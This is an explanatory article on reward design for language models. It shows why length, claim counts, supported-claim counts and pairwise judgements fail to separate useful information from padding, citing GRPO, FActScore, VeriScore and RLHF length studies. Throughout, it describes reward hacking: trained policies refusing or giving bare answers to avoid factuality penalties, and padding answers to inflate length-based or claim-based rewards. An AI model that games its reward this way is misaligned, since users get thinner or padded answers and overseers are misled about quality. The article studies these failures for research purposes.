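# Why length, claim counts, detail scores and pairwise relevance fail to tell useful information from padding in reward design

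## What are richness proxies, and why are they added to rewards?

A richness proxy is a measurable stand-in for how much useful information a language model's response contains. The usual proxies are the response's length, the number of factual claims in it, the number of those claims that a checker finds supported, and a second model's judgment of whether the response is better than a reference answer. Designers add them to the reward, the score that training pushes the model to raise, when they want the model to stop hallucinating (inventing facts) but remain informative.

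The two aims conflict because a model that loses reward for unsupported statements can learn either to be more accurate or to make fewer statements, and making fewer statements is usually easier.

### How a reward changes a policy

Reinforcement learning treats a model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. At each step the policy generates some responses, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. The reward is the only information about the designer's goals that training uses. If the reward leaves out completeness, nothing in training preserves it, and the policy may raise its reward in ways that do not serve the designer's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

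Much of the recent work on long answers uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's mean. Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The mean is 0.85, so their advantages over the mean are +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. Training makes the first two responses more probable and the last two less probable.

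The standard formula, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out, also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Here that is about 0.11, so the advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would produce the same four advantages. Under this formula, a short answer needs only a slightly higher reward than the longer ones, provided the difference is consistent.

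### Scoring a response claim by claim

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a long answer about the history of a hospital is harder to check because it may contain dozens of statements, only some of them true. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed scoring such text by its atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information.

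Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, adapted the idea to subjects other than biography. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. A model goes through the response one sentence at a time, with a few neighbouring sentences for context, and writes out each verifiable claim so that it makes sense alone. It replaces pronouns with names and skips advice, opinion and fiction.
2. Each claim becomes a Google query, and the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results serve as evidence.
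3. A model compares the claim with the evidence. A claim counts as supported only if every part of it is. For "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S.", the evidence must bear out the founding, the year and the place. All other claims count as unsupported.
4. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. A response with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 80%.

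The label "supported" means that search results back a claim, which is not quite the same as the claim being true. Human annotators who labelled 320 claims for Song and colleagues found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted, and the search results were inconclusive for nearly all the rest. A policy trained on these labels is therefore penalised as much for a correct but obscure fact as for an invented one, which further encourages it to stick to well-documented facts.

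The procedure is also expensive and slow. Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per response. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues report in *VeriFastScore* that automatic claim-by-claim checking takes upwards of 100 seconds per response, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) measured about two minutes for the original VeriScore in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, search and verification calls in parallel. Their training set held about 4,000 prompts, with four responses to each. Checking those 16,000 responses one after another would take about 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one.

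### Why precision alone favours short answers

A response with one correct fact scores 100%, the same as a response with fifty correct facts and no errors. Chen and colleagues point out that the single fact is far easier to produce.

How strongly this favours brevity depends on how the reward treats a partly correct answer. If each of a policy's claims independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an all-or-nothing reward, which gives credit only when every claim is supported, will credit an answer with one claim 95% of the time, an answer with ten claims 60% of the time, and an answer with fifty claims 8% of the time. Under a reward equal to the precision ratio, the expected score in this idealised case is 95% at any length, so there is no pressure towards short answers.

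Real claims, however, are not equally likely to be correct. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, precision was significantly worse later in a response for all three systems. They thought that models tend to state widely repeated facts such as nationality and profession first, and that early errors carry over into later sentences. If each claim is riskier than the last, adding claims lowers the expected ratio. The four GRPO responses above could have earned their rewards this way, with 1 supported claim out of 1, 9 out of 10, 16 out of 20, and 21 out of 30. Training would then reinforce the response with one supported claim and suppress the response with 21.

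Chen and colleagues saw the effect before they used reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest precision. Average precision over six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while supported claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The fine-tuning also taught the model to reason at length before answering, so selecting for precision may not explain the whole drop in claims. When they later built pairs of better and worse responses for a different training method, they discarded pairs whose lengths differed by more than 10%, because more factual responses tended to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to write shorter responses.

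A precision reward does not always shorten answers, though. When the same researchers ran GRPO on precision alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Their formula divided supported claims by total claims plus one to avoid division by zero, so a single correct claim earns 1/2 and fifty correct claims earn 50/51. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), who tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, observe that the added one rewards additional claims whenever precision stays constant.

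### The collapse into short answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used the harsher, all-or-nothing reward and tracked how the number of claims changed. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, with a variant of GRPO on a mixture of short factual questions, mathematics problems (a quarter of them unanswerable) and long-answer questions. Some of the long-answer questions came with a document. For the others, the judge had source documents that the policy could not see.

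Wang and colleagues gave a long answer a reward of 1 if the judge model found all its claims supported and 0 if even one failed. They then subtracted up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text and up to 0.2 for thin content. The second penalty was meant to discourage brevity, but it was small. A bare answer with no errors still earned 0.8, while a full answer earned 1.0 if it had no errors and 0 if it had one unsupported claim. Adding detail therefore raised the expected reward only if the policy had a better than 80% chance of getting every claim past the judge.

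The table gives their results for the version in which the judge scored only the final answer, not the model's preliminary reasoning. FACTS Grounding tests answers drawn from a supplied document, LongFact tests answers of several paragraphs to open questions, and FActScore tests biographies.

| Model | Benchmark | Answers with every claim correct | Share of claims correct | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
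| Qwen3-4B | FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 82.4% | 83.6% → 92.6% | 8.5 → 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | LongFact | 38.0% → 74.7% | 89.9% → 96.2% | 22.6 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | FActScore | 5.0% → 44.0% | 28.7% → 52.2% | 16.6 → 5.2 |
| MiMo-7B | FACTS Grounding | 35.0% → 82.3% | 85.2% → 95.4% | 14.2 → 6.2 |
| MiMo-7B | LongFact | 32.0% → 43.0% | 84.7% → 90.5% | 23.3 → 15.9 |
| MiMo-7B | FActScore | 1.0% → 21.2% | 19.1% → 32.7% | 19.7 → 9.6 |

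Accuracy rose and the number of claims fell in every row. Multiplying the last two columns shows how many correct claims the policy gave up. On LongFact, an average Qwen3-4B answer went from about 20.3 correct claims and 2.3 incorrect ones to 10.8 and 0.4, a loss of roughly five correct claims for each incorrect claim removed. On the biographies, the same model dropped more than nine incorrect claims per answer and only about two correct ones, so saying less is mostly an improvement where a model knows little.

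Wang and colleagues counted responses without claims as correct, including refusals to answer long-form questions, and this inflates the middle column. From reading the outputs, they found that the trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the FActScore questions, so refusals could account for a large part of the rise to 44.0%. Min and colleagues instead leave refusals out of the average, and Amatya and colleagues give a response without claims a precision of zero.

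The LongFact rows may also be more trustworthy than the FACTS Grounding ones. The model that judged responses during training also graded the FACTS Grounding test, so the policies could have learned that judge's biases. A different model with web search access graded LongFact and FActScore, though on only 100 questions each.

Results on short questions support the same conclusion. A correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so refusing was always better than answering wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%, so it had learned to decline rather than learned new facts. On the easier TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8% while its right answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%, so part of that gain was real knowledge or better recall. MiMo-7B learned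 caution first on TriviaQA, with errors falling steeply in the first 40 training steps and accuracy rising noticeably only afterwards.

Wang and colleagues describe models learning to give brief, uninformative answers as a common failure in their experiments and a form of reward hacking. They tried further countermeasures based on claim counts and on comparisons with the untrained model. A year later, largely the same group met the problem again in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on grounding alone, with a reward of 1 if no sentence lacked support and 0 otherwise. In early runs with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, response length dropped sharply within a few steps. They added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, but the number of factual sentences per answer still fell from 19.4 to 8.6 in that model and from 16.0 to 11.7 in Qwen3-4B.

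An extreme case from outside the group is FAITH, one of five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced. It trains on the short reference answers of question-answering datasets and accepts any response that the reference answer contains. When asked for biographies, the trained model averaged 0.6 claims per response, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. The trained model still had the highest precision of the six models compared, at 37.4%, just above the untrained model's 35.1%.

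### The four proxies

A designer who sees answers shrink in this way will look for a term that rewards substance. VeriScore, a test for finished models, already has one. It combines precision with recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. K is the median number of claims that models produce on that kind of prompt. If K is 20, a response with only one claim, which is correct, has perfect precision but 5% recall, for a combined score of about 0.10. The proxies used in training rest on the same intuition that a good answer should contain a fair amount of information.

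- Response length is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the answer. Measuring it takes no judge and practically no time, and since the failure shows itself as shrinking text, length is the most direct thing to hold up.
- Claim count is the number of atomic claims in the response, whether or not anyone has verified them. It requires a model to extract the claims but no searching, and a reward that already checks claims has the figure to hand. Its appeal over length is that greetings, opinions and connecting phrases do not count.
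- Detail level is the number of supported claims. Alone it would cost the full extraction, search and verification procedure, but precision already needs that number as its numerator, so a designer who has paid for precision gets detail level free. Invented facts add nothing to it.
- A pairwise relevance judgement is a model judge's verdict on whether the response is better than a reference response to the same question, often one written by the model before training. It costs one or two model calls and no searches. The judge reads the answer as a whole and can take account of clarity and helpfulness, which counting cannot reach.

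Designers can also combine richness proxies. Chen and colleagues' three-part factuality reward adds detail level and a pairwise relevance judgement to precision. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, says the two additions are meant to avoid overly short responses. Chen and colleagues also used the pairwise judgement to guard against a loss of helpfulness, by checking each response, yes or no, for whether training had made the model less helpful.

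Designers use these proxies partly because they are easy to apply. The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues groups all four as global proxies because each applies the same rule to every question. A designer can run the same few lines of code over thousands of prompts on any subject, without anyone having to specify what a good answer to each one would contain.

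## What makes information useful, and why can a single count not detect it?

A statement is useful when it reduces the reader's uncertainty about the question they asked. Padding is text a writer could delete without making the answer less useful to that reader. Whether a statement is useful or padding therefore depends on the question and the reader as well as the text. The year a bridge opened is useful to someone who asks how long it stood, but padding to someone who asks how wide it was.

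### What counts as an informative answer

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) described maxims that cooperative speakers normally follow, two of which concern quantity. The first is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and the second tells speakers not to be more informative than that. He gave the example of someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. The right number depends on the job, so nobody could work it out by examining the screws.

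Grice had doubts about the second maxim, because saying too much might only waste time. He noted, though, that extra facts can also raise side issues or mislead hearers who assume those facts have a point. He suspected that another maxim, "Be relevant", already covered the problem, but he found relevance very difficult to analyse. He also described a conflict that reward designers would meet decades later, in which a speaker cannot say enough without saying something they lack evidence for.

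*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) applies a similar idea to language models, using 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. It therefore also tests whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest predicted seven years of bad luck, which is informative but false. The most truthful model answered 58% of the questions truthfully but only 21% both truthfully and informatively, so nearly two-thirds of its true answers were uninformative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

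Under the rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), an answer is informative if it offers potentially relevant information, even if that information is false, and uninformative if it is entirely off-topic. An answer that addresses only half the question therefore passes. Under Grice's first maxim, which is stricter, an answer must give as much information as its purpose requires.

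### Text, facts, surprise and usefulness

The word "information" can refer to the amount of text, the number of facts, how surprising a message is, or how useful it is. These can vary independently. For example, repeating a paragraph doubles the text without adding facts, while replacing a vague paragraph with a table of dates can add facts and shorten the text.

Information theory measures the surprise of a message with probability p as −log₂ p bits. Suppose a reader knows that a bridge fell in 1940 but considers all 366 days of that year equally likely. Learning the date gives the reader about 8.5 bits. If a dog died in the collapse and the reader considers 366 names equally likely, the dog's name also carries about 8.5 bits. Only the date helps a reader who asked when the bridge fell. A string of 20 random letters carries about 94 bits but isn't useful to any reader.

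A useful statement must tell the reader something new, as a surprising one does, but it must also remove uncertainty about the question. Because readers know different things, the same answer can be more useful to one than to another. A structural engineer, for example, may already know the date and want only the mechanism.

### The deletion test

The definitions suggest a test for any richness proxy. Deleting required content from an answer should lower the score, but deleting padding should not. The deletions have to happen one at a time because, if two sentences both give the cause of a collapse, a writer can delete either one but not both. The test sets no rule for optional details, which only some readers want.

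We can test the proxies on the question "When and why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?" A complete answer needs at least three points: the date, the wind-driven twisting that reinforced itself, and the deck's flexibility, which left it unable to resist the twisting. The facts about the collapse below come from *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT). The three answers that follow are invented, and the first is short and complete.

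> The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940. Wind set its deck twisting. The deck was too flexible to resist, and the twisting reinforced itself until the deck tore apart.

The padded answer gives the date but omits the cause.

> Thank you for asking about this famous bridge. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a suspension bridge. It linked the city of Tacoma, Washington, with the Kitsap Peninsula. Construction began in November 1938 and took nineteen months. Leon Moisseiff designed the bridge, which cost $6.4 million. It opened to traffic on 1 July 1940. Its main span was 2,800 feet long. Workers nicknamed it Galloping Gertie. It collapsed on 7 November 1940. A cocker spaniel named Tubby died in the collapse. A replacement opened in 1950.

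The long complete answer spends its extra words mostly on the cause.

> The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940, about four months after it opened. Its deck was unusually light, shallow and narrow for its span, so it had little resistance to twisting. That morning, in a wind of only about 40 miles per hour, a cable band at the middle of the span slipped, and the deck went from moving up and down to twisting. Each twist changed the airflow around the deck so that it drove the next twist harder, a process engineers call torsional flutter. The twisting grew until the deck tore apart. Engineers still disagree about some details of the cause.

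The claim counts in the table come from splitting the answers by hand, and an automatic extractor might split a few sentences differently. Coverage is the share of the three required points that an answer contains.

| Answer | Words | Claims | Supported claims | Factual precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short complete | 32 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Padded | 85 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 1 of 3 |
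| Long complete | 107 | 11 | 11 | 100% | 3 of 3 |

Length, claim count and supported-claim count all rank the padded answer above the short complete one. Both claim counts also rank it above the long complete one. Precision can't distinguish the answers because every claim in all three is true. If GRPO compared these three answers using the number of supported claims as the reward, the mean would be 9, and the advantages before scaling would be −5 for the short complete answer, +3 for the padded one and +2 for the long complete one. Training would reinforce the padded answer most, even though it leaves out the cause.

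The padded answer also shows how the proxies fail the deletion test. Removing the opening thank-you shortens the answer by eight words, while removing the date of the collapse shortens it by six, so a length reward penalises losing the greeting more. A claim count ignores the greeting, but removing the sentence about the designer and the cost lowers the count by two, while removing the date lowers it by only one.

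Coverage depends on someone's judgement about what the question requires. WSDOT treats the slipped cable band as a critical event, so a stricter checklist might include it. The short answer would then be incomplete. But any reasonable checklist would require a cause, which the padded answer lacks.

### Why the score has to depend on the question

No adjustment to these counts can make them pass the deletion test for every question. Suppose a program computes a score from the response alone, and we add one sentence to the end of the long complete answer: "A replacement opened in 1950."

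1. One person asks when and why the bridge collapsed. The added sentence is padding, so the score without it must be at least as high as the score with it.
2. Another person asks when and why the bridge collapsed and when a replacement opened. The added sentence is now required, so the score without it must be lower than the score with it.

The two pairs of responses are identical, so the program produces the same two scores for both people, and those scores cannot meet both conditions. This holds for any score that ignores the question, however sophisticated. Such scores include length, claim count and the number of supported claims, because checking a claim against evidence tests whether it is true, not whether anyone asked about it. A policy could recite one accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question and receive the same high count each time.

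Capping the count, as in VeriScore's recall, does not solve the problem. With a target of four supported claims, all three bridge answers would receive full recall, and the long complete answer would do so even without its explanation of the twisting. With a target of twelve, the padded answer would score highest.

A judge that reads the question before comparing two responses can in principle value the same sentence differently under different questions. So can a rubric, which lists the points that one question requires. The argument therefore does not apply to either. A score must use the question, but that is not enough, because a judge can read the question and still choose badly.

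A count might track the required points well enough if every training prompt asked for a short biography, because those points would be much alike. Training sets for long answers are usually more mixed. Half of the 4,000 prompts that Wang and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments came with a document, and the other half came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users.

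### Why a good correlation can fail under training

In ordinary writing, length and usefulness often go together. Someone who understands why a bridge fell usually has more to write about it than someone who doesn't. A designer who compares lengths with human ratings may therefore find a strong correlation and conclude that length is a safe reward.

However, that correlation describes only the responses the designer examined. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a particular base policy. In its traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under the base policy, but a policy optimised for average speed can achieve a lower true reward than typical human driving. The paper defines reward hacking as this kind of drop below the base policy.

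During training, the easiest ways to raise the score spread fastest through the policy's responses. Stating what a bridge cost is easy, while explaining torsional flutter takes knowledge that a small model may lack. Either adds one claim to the count if it is supported, but the explanation is more likely to fail the check. Sampled responses with more easy facts therefore tend to score higher, and training reinforces them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consequence of compression, in which a scoring rule gives many different behaviours the same score and optimisation then favours whichever is easiest to produce. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis that unifies known failures.

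Suppose a question has three required points, each worth 1 to the reader, and each filler claim (a true statement that does not address the question) reduces the answer's value by 0.1 because it wastes the reader's time. The reward is the number of supported claims.

| Stage | Required points | Filler claims | Reward | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Before training | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
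| Before training | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Early in training | 3 | 10 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Later in training | 3 | 25 | 28 | 0.5 |
| Late in training | 1 | 40 | 41 | −3.0 |

Across the three answers from before training, reward and usefulness rise together. Once an answer contains all three required points, only filler can raise the reward. In the last row, the policy has also dropped two required points. This can happen when answers have a maximum length, because a difficult claim that passes the check 60% of the time adds less expected reward than a filler claim that nearly always passes.

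### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score first rose and then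 fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula R = d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy's output probabilities have moved from the original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a related curve, R = d(α − β log d).

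Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall came mainly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Random error in the proxy would not explain it. If a proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold score. When the noise and the gold scores have equal variance, the expected gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score.

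They used answer length to illustrate two ways this could go wrong. Longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop improving beyond the lengths found there. Or length and quality might share a cause, such as having a lot of information to convey, so that making an answer longer would not improve it. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

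*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically when higher scores can indicate worse results. It models a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If extreme discrepancies are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. Richness counts could fit this description, since a question about bridges has a limited number of required points, but the supply of true sentences about bridges is practically unlimited.

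More data helps when the proxy is a learned model. In the 2022 experiments, proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores and suffered less overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence budget (how far training may move the policy) or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would only about double the divergence that the data can support, and raise the achievable gain by about 40%. Collecting more comparisons would not improve a word count or claim count, because neither is learned from them.

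These experiments measured general preference scores rather than the coverage of required points. Wang and colleagues measured coverage, using a reward that added small bonuses for supported sentences and for scoring higher than a reference answer on grounding. For Qwen3-4B, the average number of factual sentences rose from 16.0 to 19.9 while coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.418. The bonuses probably did not cause this fall, even though it looks like Goodhart's law. Most of it came from one of the four benchmarks, biographies written without a source document, where coverage dropped from about 0.39 to 0.04. Coverage there dropped almost as far under all the other rewards they tried, including one based only on coverage. On LongFact and on biographies written from a source document, sentence counts and coverage both rose. The bonus for supported sentences was only a tenth of the logarithm of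 their number, so each additional sentence adds little to the reward once an answer is long.

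## Why is response length a poor measure of information?

Response length measures the amount of text in an answer, and a policy can produce more text without adding information. A designer can reward length deliberately, with a term that rises with the number of words or tokens. A reward can also favor length unintentionally. If people who compare pairs of answers tend to choose the longer one, a reward model (a second model trained to predict their choices) learns to score longer answers higher.

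### What the extra words can contain

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues list repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases as ways models lengthen their answers. Caveats, generic background and invented detail lengthen them just as well. Each sentence below would add ten words to an answer about when and why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed.

| What it adds | Sentence |
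|---|---|
| Required explanation | Its deck was too flexible to resist twisting in wind. |
| Restatement | In summary, the collapse took place on 7 November 1940. |
| Generic caveat | Bridge failures are complex and can have many different causes. |
| Generic background | A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables between towers. |
| Invented detail | The mayor had ordered the bridge closed the previous evening. |

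The word count goes up by ten in all five cases, so length alone can't detect any of these forms of padding. Software that looks for repeated wording might catch the restatement, and a fact-checker might catch the invented order from the mayor, but both have to examine what the words say. Caveats are even harder to judge because some are informative. A reader who wants to know why the bridge fell may benefit from learning that engineers still disagree about some details, but not from being told that bridge failures are complex.

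### From preference data to a longer policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a policy trains against the reward model's scores. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length at all three steps, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people judged answers to general questions. In Stack, votes on the Stack Exchange websites ranked answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a model wrote both responses, one of them under instructions that made it worse, and no one judged them.

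The longer response won only 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The first two figures come from human readers, who may have been right to prefer longer answers, since these often do contain more of what someone needs. Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to lengthen answers without improving them and see whether readers still preferred the longer versions.

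The reward model turned this mild tendency into a strong one. Singhal and colleagues used the standard Bradley–Terry formula, under which a reward model that gives scores R₁ and R₂ to two responses predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the model could detect only which of two WebGPT answers was longer. The best fit would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, in every pair. The model would never score the shorter answer higher, even though people preferred it in 44% of the pairs.

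Reward model scores can track length closely. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT reward model matched the human choice 61.5% of the time, only about six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

To find out why, they tracked how confidently each reward model ranked each training pair over the course of training. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward models had learned little from them. The confident rankings, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. The reward models seem to have relied on a small number of easy pairs where length predicted the correct ranking.

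Singhal and colleagues also rebalanced the data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance, so that reward model had apparently learned little apart from length. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy stayed well above chance, falling from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

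In the last step, Singhal and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, and penalized it for drifting too far from the starting model's outputs.

| Preference data | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Tokens per answer, before → after | Share of reward gain not due to longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
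| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |

The last column comes from sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after training within each band. An improvement within a band can't be due to more than 20 tokens of extra length. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from answers moving into longer bands.

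That 2.0% figure is less precise than it looks, because the WebGPT answers from before and after training overlapped little in length. With a stronger penalty for drifting, which kept answers to about 120 tokens, the share rose to 15.1%. On Stack, answers were already close to the maximum length before training, which left less room to gain reward by lengthening them. The method also credits length with any real improvement that takes more words, such as an added explanation. It therefore measures how much of the reward gain depended on longer answers, and probably overstates how much came from padding.

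### Paying for length and nothing else

If a learned reward is mostly a reward for length, then an explicit reward for length should work about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with the formula

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. With their WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, an answer of 156 earns 1, and an answer of 234 earns 0.5 again. The formula takes no account of the question or of anything the answer says.

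A panel of model judges, a common substitute for human raters, then compared each trained policy with the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset.

| Method | WebGPT win rate (tokens) | Stack win rate (tokens) | RLCD win rate (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula, no penalty for drifting | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
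| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula matched the learned reward models to within two points on every dataset. This could mean that the reward models had learned little of value beyond length, or that the model judges favored longer responses.

The judges' preference for longer answers can't be the whole explanation, though. On WebGPT and RLCD, the policy trained on the length formula beat the starting model more often than the longest-of-eight answers did, even though its answers were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this was due to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Repetitive or degenerate text is improbable under that model, so the penalty discourages that kind of padding, and the policy may then have to lengthen its answers with description. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT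 and RLCD grew longer and win rates fell.

These results partly support length as a reward, since judges preferred answers produced with a modest length target and a penalty that restrained the policy. But the penalty discourages only text that the starting model would seldom write. Such models readily write generic background and polite caveats, so the penalty would do little to prevent them.

### Length in current reward models

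Researchers soon tried to train reward models whose scores don't depend on length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) cite *ODIN* (2024) as one such attempt in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, but their experiments show that the problem persists. They trained the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 400 steps of standard GRPO with a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the reward had no explicit length term.

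Li and colleagues tested the policies on two sets of prompts, using model judges for both. Arena-Hard-Auto reports the judge's preferences without adjusting for length, while AlpacaEval statistically corrects for it. For comparison, they also trained policies with a reward that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to the others in its group.

| Policy | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
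|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, length-adjusted reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, length-adjusted reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Under standard GRPO, the average Qwen3-8B answer on Arena-Hard-Auto doubled in length, and its score rose by 13.4 points. The extra text probably didn't improve the answers, because the length-adjusted policy in the third row scored 2.2 points higher with answers about as long as the original ones. The problem is clearer with Qwen3-4B. Its uncorrected score rose by 19.2 points while its length-corrected score fell by 6.2, so whether training appears to have helped depends on which score is used.

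Li and colleagues measured token counts and judges' preferences, but not which points each answer covered. Some of the extra thousand tokens may therefore have been optional detail that a few readers would want. But the policy could get a higher score from the judge without those tokens.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined the reward models directly, including the one Li and colleagues used. They built their test from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, because a correct solution stays correct when someone expands it. For each problem, they obtained three solutions from a Llama model.

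1. The incorrect solution averaged 184 words.
2. The concise correct solution averaged 171 words.
3. The verbose correct solution averaged 477 words. The model produced it by rewriting the concise one with more explanation and context, under instructions to keep the same answer.

They then checked how often each reward model scored a correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model that judged only correctness would do equally well with the concise and verbose versions. The table's last column comes from RewardBench2, a separate test that covers subjects including safety, reasoning and chat.

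| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Correlation of reward with length, RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 |

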